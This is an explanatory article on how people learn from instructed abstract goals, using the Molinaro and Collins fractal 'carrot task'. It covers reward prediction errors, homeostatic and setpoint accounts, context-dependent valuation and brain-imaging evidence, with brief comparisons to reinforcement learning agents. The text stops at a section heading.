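# How people assign value to abstract goals, what this costs them, and how reinforcement learning agents compare

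## Rewards, goals and learning from outcomes

People can learn from an outcome that matters only because someone has told them it counts as success. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*, studied how people learn from goals that someone else has just given them, using a task like the following. A participant sees two unfamiliar abstract pictures, one labelled "Goal" and the other "Nongoal". She then sees an image of a vegetable, such as a carrot, and has to press J, K or L. The one correct key for that vegetable brings up the goal picture, now without its label, and the other keys bring up the nongoal picture. There are six vegetables, each shown about a dozen times. By the end she gets most of them right, although no correct press has earned her food, money or even a point.

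Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. Psychologists use the term for trial-and-error learning in animals and people, and computer scientists use it for a family of algorithms that improve their choices in a similar way. Both fields have mostly worked with rewards that need no explanation. A hungry rat gets food, a student gets points, and a program gets a number that its engineer wrote into the task. The carrot task, by contrast, provides only a picture and an instruction about it.

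### States, actions, outcomes and rewards

A *state* is the situation as the learner represents it, such as a carrot on the screen. An *action* is something the learner can do in that state, such as pressing K. The *outcome* is what follows, in this case one of the two abstract pictures. A *reward* is a number for how good the outcome is, and the *reward function* is the rule that gives each outcome its number. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) gives the example of a person in a kitchen, for whom the fridge might have a value of 0, because they are indifferent to it, and the chocolate bar inside a value of 10. Outcomes the person would rather avoid get negative numbers.

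Outcome and reward are easy to confuse because nobody has to distinguish them when the outcome is food or points. The carrot task separates them by giving two volunteers different reward functions for the same outcome. Both can see the same picture, but it is worth 1 to one of them and 0 to the other because the experimenter swapped the labels.

*Value* is the reward a learner expects, as opposed to the reward it has just received. In a long task, value includes later rewards, so a chess move that captures nothing can have a high value if it tends to lead to a win. In the carrot task, each press has an immediate result, so the value of pressing K for the carrot is only the reward the volunteer expects from that press.

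Researchers define "reward" in different ways, which Molinaro and Collins (2023) compare in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*. In psychology, a reward is a positive event that makes an animal more likely to repeat what it did. In computer science, it is the number that the environment returns after an action. Molinaro and Collins propose that a reward is a signal of how well the agent is doing toward its current goal. This definition suits the carrot task, but it assumes that goals determine rewards. Under the psychological definition, researchers would have to test whether the goal picture is a reward by seeing whether people come to repeat the presses that produce it.

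### How one outcome changes the next choice

Suppose the learner keeps a running estimate, $Q$, for every pairing of an image with a key. Six images and three keys make a table of eighteen numbers. After each press the learner compares the reward $r$ with the estimate for the key just pressed. The gap is the *reward prediction error*:

$$\delta = r - Q$$

A positive error means that the outcome was better than expected, and a negative error that it was worse. The learner then moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward, which is the *delta rule*:

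$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q + \alpha \times (r - Q)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the *learning rate*, a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the learner ignores outcomes, and at 1 it uses only the latest one.

Dopamine-releasing cells deep in the brain track prediction errors, firing more when a reward is larger than expected and less when it is smaller. In *How Working Memory and Reinforcement Learning Are Intertwined*, Yoo and Collins describe this pattern as the core of a dominant theory of how the brain learns from outcomes.

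The estimates still have to become key presses. Always taking the key with the highest estimate would be one way, but people waver and slip, so modellers usually turn the estimates into probabilities with the *softmax* rule:

$$P(\text{key}) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(\text{key})}}{\sum_{i} e^{\beta Q(i)}}$$

The sum is over all the keys. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the learner's choices depend on its estimates. If $\beta$ is 0, the learner is equally likely to choose any key, whatever it has learned, and if $\beta$ is large, it almost always chooses the key with the highest $Q$, even when the lead is small.

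The settings that Molinaro and Collins (2025), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, gave their model make a convenient worked case. All three keys start at $Q = 1/3$, as they should for someone who is guessing, and $\beta$ is 25. Let the learning rate be 0.3, a figure picked only for illustration. The volunteer sees the carrot, presses K, and gets the goal picture, so $r = 1$:

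$$\delta = 1 - 0.333 = 0.667$$

$$Q_{\text{new}} = 0.333 + 0.3 \times 0.667 = 0.533$$

J and L stay at 0.333. Putting the three estimates through softmax gives K a probability of about 99% the next time the carrot appears, up from 33%. Had K been wrong, the prediction error would have been −0.333, the new estimate 0.233, and the chance of pressing K again about 4%. (The full model is less tidy. It adds a share of purely random presses, lets the estimates drift back towards 1/3 between encounters, and allows a different learning rate for bad outcomes.)

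With a learning rate of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the same success raises K only to 0.4 and its probability to about 73%. But if $\beta$ also rises from 25 to 75, the probability after that first success is 99% again. A higher $\beta$ can compensate for a lower learning rate, which makes it harder to infer learning rates from people's behaviour. This is why Molinaro and Collins fixed $\beta$ at 25 and did not estimate it for each person.

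Starting estimates also affect how much a learner can learn from failure. The model in *Human hacks and bugs* started every estimate at 0, so it learned nothing from a first failure ($0 - 0 = 0$). A learner that starts at 1/3 can rule out a key after one wrong press.

None of this specifies where $r$ comes from. When the screen shows "+1", the volunteer can read $r$ directly, but when it shows a swirl of purple and green, some process in the volunteer has to turn the swirl into a 1 before the delta rule can use it.

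### Primary and secondary rewards

In the standard account from research on animal learning, outcomes get their value in two ways. A *primary reward*, such as food or water, meets a bodily need, and evolution has set its value. A *secondary reward*, such as money or points, has gained its value by being paired with other rewards in the past.

Rigoli describes how this happens in the laboratory. A rat repeatedly sees a light and then gets food, until the light alone makes it salivate. Later the rat finds a lever that only turns on the light, and it presses the lever repeatedly. The usual formula for the first stage is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which is the delta rule with the light in place of the key. Each pairing moves the value of the light towards the value of the food by a fixed share of the difference, so the light gains secondary value through repetition. If the food is worth 1, the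 light starts at 0 and the share is 0.3, then the light is worth 0.3 after one pairing, 0.51 after two, and passes 0.9 at the seventh.

The rat does not seem to press for the light only because it expects food. In a 2005 experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, which Rigoli discusses at length, a light first became a signal for sugar water. The experimenters then gave the rats the sugar together with a chemical that made them ill, which spoiled the sugar's appeal. The rats kept pressing for the light anyway, so at least part of its value no longer depended on the sugar.

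The goal picture fits neither class. It is not a primary reward, because it meets no bodily need. It is not a secondary reward either, because the volunteer has never seen it before, so it has never come with food, money or anything else she wanted. Its value comes from one sentence of instruction, and she can start learning from it on the first trial. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2026), the published version of their preprint, therefore proposes a third class, *goal-dependent outcomes*, which have value only because they match what the person is currently trying to achieve. Brain imaging gives this some support. *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes* (McDougle, Ballard, Baribault and colleagues, 2022) found reward-like signals when people learned from such pictures.

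The third class may not be needed. Rigoli raises a doubt that applies to instructed goals in general. People who do what an experimenter asks may not value success at the task itself. They may want to feel capable, avoid boredom, impress the experimenter or simply comply, and the task is then a means to one of those ends. On this view, the picture stands in for approval, which is already a familiar reward.

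The volunteer may indeed want approval in the end, and the carrot task cannot rule this out. But that motive would not explain how the picture came to stand for approval. The light came to stand for sugar through repeated pairing, whereas the picture acquired its meaning at once, through an instruction. Rigoli also describes individuals acquiring a reward by adopting what they see others seek, but the volunteer has not watched anybody seek this picture. The third class is therefore best taken as a claim about how an outcome gets its value, which leaves open what people ultimately want. This claim also suggests a difference to test for. The light kept some of its value after the sugar had lost its own, but a picture that is valuable only by instruction should lose its value, at least early on, as soon as the experimenter gives the "Goal" label to a different one.

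### What a goal is

In *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, Molinaro and Collins define a *goal* as a representation of a future state that an agent is motivated to bring about. The volunteer's goal is to get a particular picture onto the screen. This is a future state because the picture is not there yet, and it counts as a goal only if she is motivated to bring it about, since she can also imagine pictures without trying to produce them.

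The word "representation" matters most for what follows. People can value points without representing a goal of this kind, or at least without representing a new one, because "+1" is always good. But the goal picture looks no better than the nongoal picture, so if the volunteer forgets which is which, she learns nothing from the feedback, even though the screen is exactly the same. The reward function for this task exists only as long as she has the goal in mind or can recall it.

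Outside the laboratory, how rewarding an outcome is usually depends on the person's goal. Molinaro and Collins give the example of two skiers on the same slope, one looking for friends and the other racing a slalom. Reaching the friends is a reward for the first skier but a nuisance for the second. Finishing a marathon or a crossword is likewise rewarding to people who have made it their goal.

### Keeping the goal in mind

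People would hold such a goal in *working memory*. Yoo and Collins define this as a process for holding a small amount of information in mind for a short time, after it can no longer be seen or heard, so that one can use it in thought and action. A standard example is remembering a phone number long enough to dial it. Working memory is limited. As the number of items increases, people recall them less accurately and respond more slowly, and longer delays and distractions also impair performance. Longer-term memory has no such limit, and its contents last without active maintenance.

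Working memory and attention are part of *executive function*, a set of control processes that keeps a goal active while a person works towards it. Rmus, McDougle and Collins, in *The Role of Executive Function in Shaping Reinforcement Learning*, argue that these processes supply the inputs to reinforcement learning. Attention picks out the features that make up the state, so a learner who has noticed that only colour matters can ignore shape. Knowing whether one is using a PC or a Mac narrows down which keys will copy text. Executive function may also help determine what counts as a reward, although Rmus and colleagues describe the evidence for this as early.

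They also point out that the standard delta rule, unlike human learning, has no capacity limit. Adding six more vegetables expands the table from eighteen numbers to thirty-six, but each number still changes by the same share of its prediction error every time it comes up. People learn much less efficiently when they have to learn more associations in parallel than working memory can hold. This suggests that people supplement slow, incremental updating by remembering, for as long as they can, that K was right for the carrot.

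This may cause a problem for the volunteer. In Molinaro and Collins's 2026 version of the task, the labelled pictures disappear after 1.8 seconds, so she has to remember the goal while the carrot appears and she chooses a key, and then check the feedback against it. The same small memory store also helps her remember which key goes with which vegetable. Molinaro and Collins propose that these two jobs compete, so that holding the goal leaves fewer resources for learning. When the feedback is given in points, she doesn't have a new picture to remember.

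A standard artificial agent does not seem to have this problem. Its engineer writes the reward function, and the agent receives the reward as a number after each action. Reading that number does not interfere with learning. Even a goal-conditioned agent receives its current goal as an input, so it does not have to struggle to remember it. The comparison may be less simple than it looks, depending on the answers to three questions. How does a goal turn an outcome into a reward? How does this process interfere with a person's learning? And do artificial agents face the same difficulty, perhaps in another part of the process, when their goals change or they have to set their own?

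## How goals change the value of familiar outcomes

Rats don't have to learn to value food, but how much they value it depends on their needs. The longer a rat has gone without eating, the more times it will press a lever for one portion. A reward function that assigned every portion the same number would not capture this. So even for a primary reward such as food, some process has to compute $r$ from more than the outcome itself.

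### Food and the body's setpoints

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose that this process compares the state of the body with a target. They describe the state, $H$, as a list of quantities such as glucose level and temperature. Each quantity $h_i$ has a *setpoint* $h_i^*$, which is its ideal level. The *drive*, $D$, measures how far the whole state is from its setpoints:

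$$D(H) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n}$$

The constants $n$ and $m$ determine how steeply drive rises as the gaps widen. If an outcome changes the state by $K$, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

$$r = D(H) - D(H + K)$$

Suppose energy is the only quantity that matters, its setpoint is 10 units, and a meal supplies 2 units. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, drive equals the square of the gap between the current energy level and the setpoint.

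| Energy before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 36 | 28 |
| 7 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same meal is worth 28 to a very hungry animal and 8 to one that is nearly full, and an animal that is already full would do better not to eat it.

Much of this result comes from the exponents. If $n$ and $m$ were both 1, drive would equal the gap, and the meal would be worth 2 to both the animal at 2 units and the animal at 7. A setpoint alone makes it bad to eat past the target, but does not make food lose value as the animal approaches it. Keramati and Gutkin get this gradual loss by requiring $n > m > 1$. This requirement also makes needs compete. If the animal at 7 units is also 6 units short of water, the meal is worth only about 1.1, because thirst accounts for nearly all of the animal's drive. Such competition fits experiments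 in which hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

The animal can then use $r$ to learn with the delta rule as before. Keramati and Gutkin prove that a learner that maximises these rewards also keeps its body as close to the setpoints as it can, provided that it gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones. Without that condition, the reward lost when drive rises would equal the reward gained when it falls back. The total reward would then depend only on the animal's internal state at the start and end, so an animal that nearly starved before eating would score as well as one that ate promptly.

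The idea that reward is the reduction of a need goes back to the psychologist Clark Hull in the 1940s, but it is hard to reconcile with experiments in which animals had their needs met without eating or drinking. In one experiment, thirsty animals could peck a new key for water. Those that received the water by mouth learned to peck the key, but those that received the same amount through a tube into the stomach did not. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the animal estimates $K$ from taste and smell, long before digestion has any effect. It therefore estimates a $K$ of zero for water it cannot taste and too high a $K$ for saccharin, which has no calories.

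Their account of very palatable food, which animals keep eating after they have had enough, is less neat. It adds a constant to the reward that does not depend on need, so part of the food's value no longer comes from getting closer to a setpoint.

A glucose setpoint is also not quite a goal as the previous section uses the term. An animal can be hungry without representing a future glucose level, and it cannot forget its setpoint the way the volunteer in the carrot task can forget which picture is the goal.

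### Setpoints for abstract aims

Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, extend the idea to aims that people do have to represent. They start from what they call the reward paradox. A program that learns a video game receives its score through a separate input, but nothing in nature sends out a score. The taste of an apple is a sensation like any other, and the animal has to infer how good it is. They propose that people form setpoints for such things as financial stability, moral worth and professional status, and that reward is again the reduction in distance:

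$$R_{t+1} = \delta_t - \delta_{t+1}$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the distance from the desired state at time $t$. In the carrot task, the volunteer's distance from the goal is 1 before she presses a key. The goal picture reduces it to 0, giving a reward of 1, and the nongoal picture leaves it at 1, giving a reward of 0.

Juechems and Summerfield's main example is a student choosing a career. If she had to compare every possible future to find the most rewarding one, she would never finish. They suggest that she first picks a state, such as being a lawyer, and then does whatever brings it closer. She applies to law school, and to get in she studies for her exams, which means turning down a party. The theory can also explain why people stop when they could easily get more. They cite a study of taxi drivers who tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on days when customers were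 plentiful. A driver who simply wanted money would work longer on those days.

Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues tested this more directly in *A Network for Computing Value Equilibrium in the Human Medial Prefrontal Cortex*. Participants stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants, and the zoo's earnings depended on the number of whichever animal it had fewer of. If the zoo had two lions and six elephants, adding a lion raised earnings but adding an elephant did not. Participants considered both the zoo's imbalance and the animals on offer when deciding whether to even up the numbers. Activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain near the midline, tracked how far a choice restored the balance, regardless of the total number of animals.

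The experiment shows that the value of a lion can depend on what the zoo lacks. But the payment rule made balance profitable, so someone who cared only about money would also have tried to keep the numbers even. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people pursue balance between aims when nobody pays them for it.

The theory has other gaps, several of which Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge. People buy shoes on impulse and eat dessert when full, apparently just because they like to. Many people also go on wanting money however much they have, which is hard to explain with a setpoint for wealth. Distance is also much harder to define for careers than for glucose. Passing an exam brings a student closer to being a lawyer, but it is unclear by how much. Unless a theory specifies this in advance, almost any choice can be explained by assuming a suitable setpoint and measure of distance.

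The largest gap is the origin of the setpoints. Evolution can supply one for hydration, but hardly one for becoming a lawyer. In standard RL, an agent would choose the goal that promised the most reward. If reward is progress towards a goal, that answer is circular, as Juechems and Summerfield say themselves. They suggest that basic needs give rise to simple goals, which require more complex ones, and that people copy goals from friends and advertising. Then they admit that "we do not know how goals are computed". Their theory is thus mainly about what happens once a goal is in place. (Later work on how people and machines choose goals takes up the rest.)

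### Choosing the best and choosing the worst

It is hard to tell how much an ordinary choice depends on the goal when the goal never changes. In most experiments on choice, people pick the item they like most. The most rewarding item is then also the one that best fits the task, so what looks like an effect of reward could be due to how well the item fits the task.

Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, separated an item's reward value from its fit with the goal by sometimes asking people to choose the worst item. Thirty people first rated consumer products from 0 to 10 by how much they would like to have them. They then saw sets of four products and picked the one they liked most in one block of 60 trials and the one they liked least in another block of 60. Another thirty people did the same in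 a brain scanner, with 72 choices of each kind.

People chose faster when the items better fitted the instruction, whether that was to pick the best product or the worst. When people were choosing the best, the estimates imply that going from the least to the most attractive sets shortened choice times by about 28% in the first study and 32% in the scanner study. When they were choosing the worst, the same change lengthened choice times by about 52% and 46%. Earlier studies had found that people choose faster when all the options are good, and a natural explanation was that the prospect of reward sped them up, but in that case good options should have sped up both tasks. When Frömer and colleagues included both how rewarding the set was and how well its items fitted the instruction in a single analysis, only fit predicted speed.

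Two more behavioural studies found the same pattern. One used only the "choose the worst" instruction, in case people had treated it as a reversal of the task they had just done. The other gave people one of the products, depending on their choices, in case they had ignored reward because the earlier choices were hypothetical.

Frömer and colleagues reproduced the pattern in people's choice times with a standard model of choice, in which evidence for each option builds up and competes with the evidence for the others until one option reaches a threshold. When the evidence for all four options is strong, one of them reaches the threshold sooner. If the inputs are the liking ratings, the model always chooses faster from attractive sets, and it picks the best product whatever the instruction. Reversing the ratings for the choose-worst blocks was enough to make its choice times follow the same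 pattern as people's.

The brain scan results were more mixed. Frömer and colleagues focused on the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where activity usually rises with the value of what people are choosing. Suppose someone looking for the worst product picks a mug rated 1 over three items rated 8. The mug is 7 points below the alternatives in reward but 7 points above them in fit. Activity in these regions rose with the chosen item's advantage in fit. The researchers found no brain region that tracked its advantage in reward, even with a lenient statistical threshold.

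Activity in the same regions also rose with how rewarding the four products were as a set, whichever instruction people were following. The estimated effect (0.21) was about as large as that of the chosen item's advantage in fit (0.22), so the word "dominates" in the paper's title describes the choice times better than the brain data. People's ratings of how much they liked each set also followed its overall reward and did not depend on the task. Frömer and colleagues suggest that people automatically appraise the options alongside the comparison that decides their choice. If that is right, a goal changes which option people choose, but they still notice how appealing the options are.

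These studies show that an instruction can reverse how people weigh familiar products when choosing. But participants didn't have to learn anything, so the studies don't show that finding the worst product acts as a reward, in the sense of changing what people choose later.

### Judging an outcome by its alternatives

Learning experiments come closer to showing this. In the usual design, people learn about options in fixed pairs and later choose between options from different pairs. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) reanalysed one such experiment with 800 participants. Some pairs paid 10 points or nothing, and others paid 1 point or nothing. In each pair, the better option paid out 75% of the time and the worse option 25%. Participants later chose between the worse option from a 10-point pair, worth 2.5 points on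 average, and the better option from a 1-point pair, worth 0.75. They chose the option with the higher average payoff only 42% of the time.

The delta rule from the previous section would not produce this mistake, because its estimates would settle near 2.5 and 0.75. The value people learned for an option seems to have depended on the other option in the pair, which researchers call *context-dependent valuation*.

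Molinaro and Collins explain it by a goal that the participants set themselves, which was to pick the best option available. Reaching that goal is rewarding in its own right and adds to the reward from the points:

$$r_{\text{total}} = \omega \times g + (1 - \omega) \times r$$

Here $g$ is 1 if the outcome was the best one available and 0 if it was not, $r$ is the number of points divided by the largest prize in the experiment, and $\omega$ is the weight on the goal. The average weight for the 800 participants was 0.56. At that weight, winning 10 points is worth 1, and winning 1 point is worth $0.56 + 0.44 \times 0.1$, or about 0.60. Multiplying by each option's chance of winning gives 0.25 for the option from the 10-point pair and 0.45 for the one from the 1-point pair. The model therefore reproduces the participants' mistake, as it would at any weight above about 0.26.

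The main rival explanation needs no goal. Neurons can only fire so fast, so it may be efficient for the brain to rescale outcomes to fit the range it is currently dealing with. Under *range normalisation*, the subjective reward is

$$r_{\text{range}} = \frac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$$

where the minimum and maximum are those of the current context. Ten points in a 10-or-nothing pair and one point in a 1-or-nothing pair both become 1, so the two options end up at 0.25 and 0.75. The explanations are hard to tell apart in experiments like this. Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, mixed rescaled and absolute outcomes in a formula that, for their task, is mathematically equivalent to the one with the goal in it.

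Another possibility, borrowed from research on perception, is *divisive normalisation*, in which the brain divides each outcome by the sum of the outcomes on offer. An outcome of 86 points would be worth 0.86 next to 14, but only 0.57 next to 14 and 50. Bavard and Palminteri (2023), in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, tested this in eight experiments with 500 people in all, varying the number of options and the range of outcomes. Adding a third option did not make the best one less attractive and, if anything, people later chose it more often.

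Range normalisation did better, but it overvalued middle options. It places 50 points halfway between 14 and 86, yet people chose the 50-point option almost as rarely as the 14-point one. Bavard and Palminteri fixed this by raising the rescaled reward to a power, which lowers the value of the middle option. The goal account needs no extra step, because the middle option is not the best of the three and so contributes nothing to the goal.

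Divisive normalisation may still be a viable explanation. *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative* (2025) found that 98 people gave lower estimates for both of the better options when the third and worst option was more valuable. Divisive normalisation predicts this because it divides each option's value by the sum of all the values. Simple range normalisation does not predict the lower estimate for the top option, whose normalised value stays at 1. A goal of picking the best option does not predict it either, because the same option is still the best.

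Molinaro and Collins ran a new experiment with 50 people to separate the effects of goals and ranges. Each of two sets had a low, a middle and a high option, averaging 14, 50 and 86 points. Participants saw either all three options of a set or only two. In the first set, the middle option often appeared with just the low one, so it was the best available on half of its appearances. In the second set, it often appeared with just the high one, so it was never the best. Range normalisation over the whole set gives both middle options the same value. When participants later chose between them, they picked the one from the first set 76% of the time. They also rated it at about 56 points and the other at 39, although both had averaged 50. The results were the same in a second sample of 55 people.

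This is the best evidence that reaching a self-set goal changes what people learn about ordinary points, but the interpretation depends on what people treat as the context. If they treat each pair on the screen as a separate context, the first middle option is at the top of its range when paired with the low option, and the second is at the bottom of its range when paired with the high one. Range normalisation then predicts the same preference. Molinaro and Collins tried to prevent people from treating pairs this way in a control experiment that kept the unavailable option and its outcome visible. People still showed the preference, but they may have ignored the option they could not choose. *A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data* (2026) uses a mixture of two ranges, one covering all trials and the other only the current trial. Such a mixture would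 also favour the first middle option, even without a goal.

Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025) argue instead, in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, that people come to prefer what they have often chosen. Their model learns values from points in the standard way, but it also keeps a separate score for each option. This score rises whenever the person chooses that option and falls when they choose another, regardless of the outcome. Across nine new tasks with 351 people and six older data sets with 350, the model did better than the goal account and the versions of normalisation tested.

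The older data sets did not include Molinaro and Collins's experiment with the two middle options, but repetition could explain that result too. The first middle option was often the best on the screen, so participants must have chosen it far more often while they were learning. They also rated it higher, but repetition could explain this as well, because Wagner and colleagues found that people give higher ratings to options they have chosen repeatedly. Bavard and Palminteri's experiments provide some evidence against this explanation. In some versions, they forced participants to choose particular options, including the poor ones, and this made no detectable difference to later preferences. If choosing an option were enough to make people like it, forced choices might have increased preferences for the poor options, unless only free choices have this effect.

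## How a new picture comes to serve as a reward

The studies described so far used food, consumer products or points, which already had some value that a goal could raise, lower or reverse. The task with the carrot and the two abstract pictures is a harder test because the goal has to create the value. Neither picture is worth anything to the volunteer until she reads the labels.

### One trial, in pictures and in points

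The pictures are fractals, intricate patterns made by a computer. Each participant does both *Goals blocks*, where the feedback is a fractal, and *Points blocks*, where it is "+1" or "+0". Every block has six new images of one kind, such as vegetables, cartoon characters or famous monuments. Molinaro and Collins told participants that knowing the right key for one image would not help them find the right key for another, so they had to learn six separate associations.

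| Stage | Points block | Goals block |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled outcomes (1.8 seconds) | "+1" under the word "Win", "+0" under "Lose" | One fractal labelled "Goal", another labelled "Nongoal" |
| Choice (up to 1.5 seconds) | A carrot appears, and the participant presses J, K or L | The same |
| Feedback (1.5 seconds) | "+1" or "+0", without a label | One of the two fractals, without a label |
| Reward collection (during feedback) | Press D for "+1", do nothing for "+0" | Press D for the goal picture, do nothing for the other |

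In *reward collection*, participants show whether they recognise the outcome as a good one. When they press D, the black square around the outcome turns blue. This confirms that the computer recorded the press, but not that the press was right, so a participant who has forgotten which fractal was the goal can't find out by pressing D.

The Points block includes the labelled preview even though people already know that "+1" is better than "+0". The preview keeps the sequence and the key presses the same in both blocks. But unlike the fractals, "+1" is familiar and easy to take in at a glance, and it means the same thing on every trial. If people learn less well from fractals, the comparison alone can't identify which of these differences is responsible.

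The two blocks also require different reward functions. If $o_t$ is the outcome on trial $t$ and $g_t$ is that trial's goal, then

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } o_t = g_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In a Points block $g_t$ is always "+1", so the participant can use the same rule throughout. In a Goals block $g_t$ is whichever fractal the preview labelled as the goal. Molinaro and Collins propose that, at least at first, working memory matches the outcome to $g_t$ and so supplies the $r$ in the delta rule.

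### Pictures that change on every trial

If one fractal were the goal for a whole block, it might gradually gain value as participants learned to associate it with doing well. Molinaro and Collins prevented this in an online experiment by changing both fractals on every trial. Students completed three Goals blocks and three Points blocks in a mixed order, and saw each image 13 or 14 times. Each student completed more than 200 Goals trials and had to take in a newly labelled pair on every one.

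They learned anyway. In their later analysis of the 90 people they kept, Molinaro and Collins report that participants chose the right key 67% of the time in Goals blocks and 80% of the time in Points blocks. Guessing would give 33%. (The first report of the experiment, in *Human hacks and bugs*, gives 65% and 79%. Its statistical tests appear to cover 82 people rather than 90, which may explain the difference.)

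Even a perfect learner, who forgot nothing and never repeated a failed key, would make one mistake per image on average, because the first press for each image is a guess. Each image appeared 13 times, so this learner's accuracy would be about 92%. Participants' accuracy works out to about 2.6 mistakes per image in Points blocks and 4.3 in Goals blocks, compared with 8.7 for someone who guessed throughout.

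Participants were less accurate when the feedback was a new picture than when it was points. The gap narrowed with practice but had not closed by the end of the experiment. On the last two appearances of each image, accuracy was 82% for fractals and 93% for points. In the last block of each type, it was 75% for fractals and 81% for points.

Slow association cannot explain how participants learned. If fractals had gained value only through repeated pairing, as the light did for the rat, every key would have seemed equally unrewarding, and participants would have stayed at about 33% however long they practised.

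A faster kind of association might still play a part. The word "Goal" is a familiar sign of success, and perhaps the fractal beside it gains some of that word's value in a single pairing. Appearing together would not be enough, because both fractals and both labels are on the screen at once, so the participant has to read which label belongs to which fractal. She can do that only because she learned what "Goal" means long before the experiment. The instruction that gives the fractal value may therefore depend on a long history of reward, even though the fractal itself needs none.

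Pan, Molinaro and Collins set a harder test of instructions in *When 0 is good*. In half of the blocks, they told participants that "+0" was the goal. The right key then produced "+0" and both wrong keys produced "+1". Anyone who kept treating "+1" as the reward would have settled on a wrong key and scored far below chance. The 90 people in the analysis were right 71% of the time with six images to learn and 83% with two. When "+1" was the goal, the figures were 75% and 90%. An instruction can thus lead people to treat an outcome as a reward even when it ordinarily means the opposite, although they learn a little less well.

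### Recognising the goal

The collection key directly measures whether participants remembered which fractal was the goal. In the experiment with changing pictures, 95% of collection responses were correct in Goals blocks and 98% in Points blocks.

Molinaro and Collins mainly use a measure called *d-prime*, which also takes account of how ready someone is to press:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of good outcomes a person collects, and $F$ is the share of bad outcomes they collect. The function $z$ converts each share into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and about 98% becomes 2. Someone who pressed D on every trial would collect all the good and bad outcomes, showing no ability to tell them apart. The average score was 3.4 for fractals and 3.99 for points. A person would score 3.4 by collecting about 95.5% of the goal pictures and 4.5% of the others.

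These figures look somewhat better because the researchers excluded 35 of the 125 people who finished the experiment, and one reason for exclusion was collecting too few rewards. The experiment shows that people who follow the instructions can recognise a new goal after seeing it for less than two seconds, but it is less informative about how often people in general would do so.

Pressing D also doesn't show that the fractal is a reward. The participant could sort the pictures without caring which one appears. They might think "that was the goal picture, so K is right for the carrot" and remember this as a fact.

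### Reward signals in the brain

In a 2022 study that preceded the online experiment, McDougle and colleagues used brain imaging to look for signs of reward. Their participants also learned from fractals that changed on every trial, and did so less well than from points. But the task was different. Pan and colleagues describe it as a choice between two options with probabilistic feedback, so the better option did not always lead to the goal.

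This makes it harder to learn by remembering facts. In the carrot task, one success is enough to learn the answer, because K will always be right for the carrot. If the better option succeeds on, say, eight trials out of ten, a single success or failure isn't enough to identify it. The participant has to combine many outcomes, which is what the delta rule does. Prediction errors also continue for as long as the task lasts, since even someone who knows the better option can't be sure whether it will succeed on the next trial.

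McDougle and colleagues found similar signals in dopamine-related parts of the brain after goal fractals and after points. According to Molinaro and Collins, these signals were more reliable when the prefrontal cortex, which supports working memory and attention, was more active while people took in the goal. Stronger interaction between this region and reward-sensitive regions was also associated with better learning from fractals. Pan and colleagues add that prefrontal activity, both before people chose and when they saw the feedback, predicted how efficiently they learned from abstract goals.

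On such an account, people need executive function at those two moments, first to store the goal and then to compare the outcome with it.

The evidence for this is correlational, however. More alert participants might have had stronger prefrontal activity, clearer reward signals and better learning without one causing the next. An experiment that disrupted people's memory for the goal without changing the rest of the task would be a better test. Molinaro and Collins's *A goal-centric outlook on learning* still lists as an open question how the brain turns reaching a goal into a reward signal.

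One result, from the striatum, fits less well. This structure deep in the brain receives dopamine signals and is central to theories of how people learn from reward. In its upper inner part, the dorsomedial striatum, the prediction-error signal after fractal feedback was not statistically significant. But when McDougle and colleagues compared the fractal and points conditions across the whole brain, they found no difference between them.

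These two results are compatible, because a signal can fall short of significance in one condition without being reliably weaker than in the other. Comparisons across the whole brain can also miss small differences, because testing so many places at once requires a strict threshold. The result in the dorsomedial striatum may reflect a weaker reward signal from fractals, as Molinaro and Collins suspected, or it may be noise. Still, "similar" signals should not be taken to be identical.

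### Whether the picture feels rewarding

Even a strong signal in these regions would not show that people enjoy seeing the fractal. Rmus and colleagues point out that reaching a subgoal, a step on the way to a final reward, also seems to activate reward regions, although the step is not rewarding in itself. Similarly, when Frömer and colleagues told people to choose the worst product, the instruction changed activity in reward regions but not how much people said they liked the products.

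At the end of the experiment with changing pictures, Molinaro and Collins also asked participants to rate how rewarding it had felt to get each kind of outcome, from 1 for "not at all" to 5 for "very much". They rated the goal pictures, which were fractals, as moderately rewarding, with an average of 3.49, only slightly below the 3.69 for points.

The ratings are some evidence that reaching the goal felt good, but they don't separate feelings about the fractal from feelings about the success it stood for. Someone who enjoys getting an answer right could give a rating of 4 without feeling anything about the picture. The students also gave their ratings from memory, after several hundred trials. Points are not a clear standard of real reward here either, because the students received course credit for their time and "+1" was also mainly a sign that they had pressed the right key.

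Calling the fractal a "reward" can mean at least two things in this research. It can mean that the fractal gives people a pleasant feeling, for which the ratings are the main evidence. It can also mean that the fractal supplies the number $r$ in the delta rule, which could be true whatever people feel. The brain signals support the second claim more than the first, but not conclusively. Pan and colleagues explain their own results best with working memory and a habit-like process, without reinforcement learning.

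### Whether only people can do this

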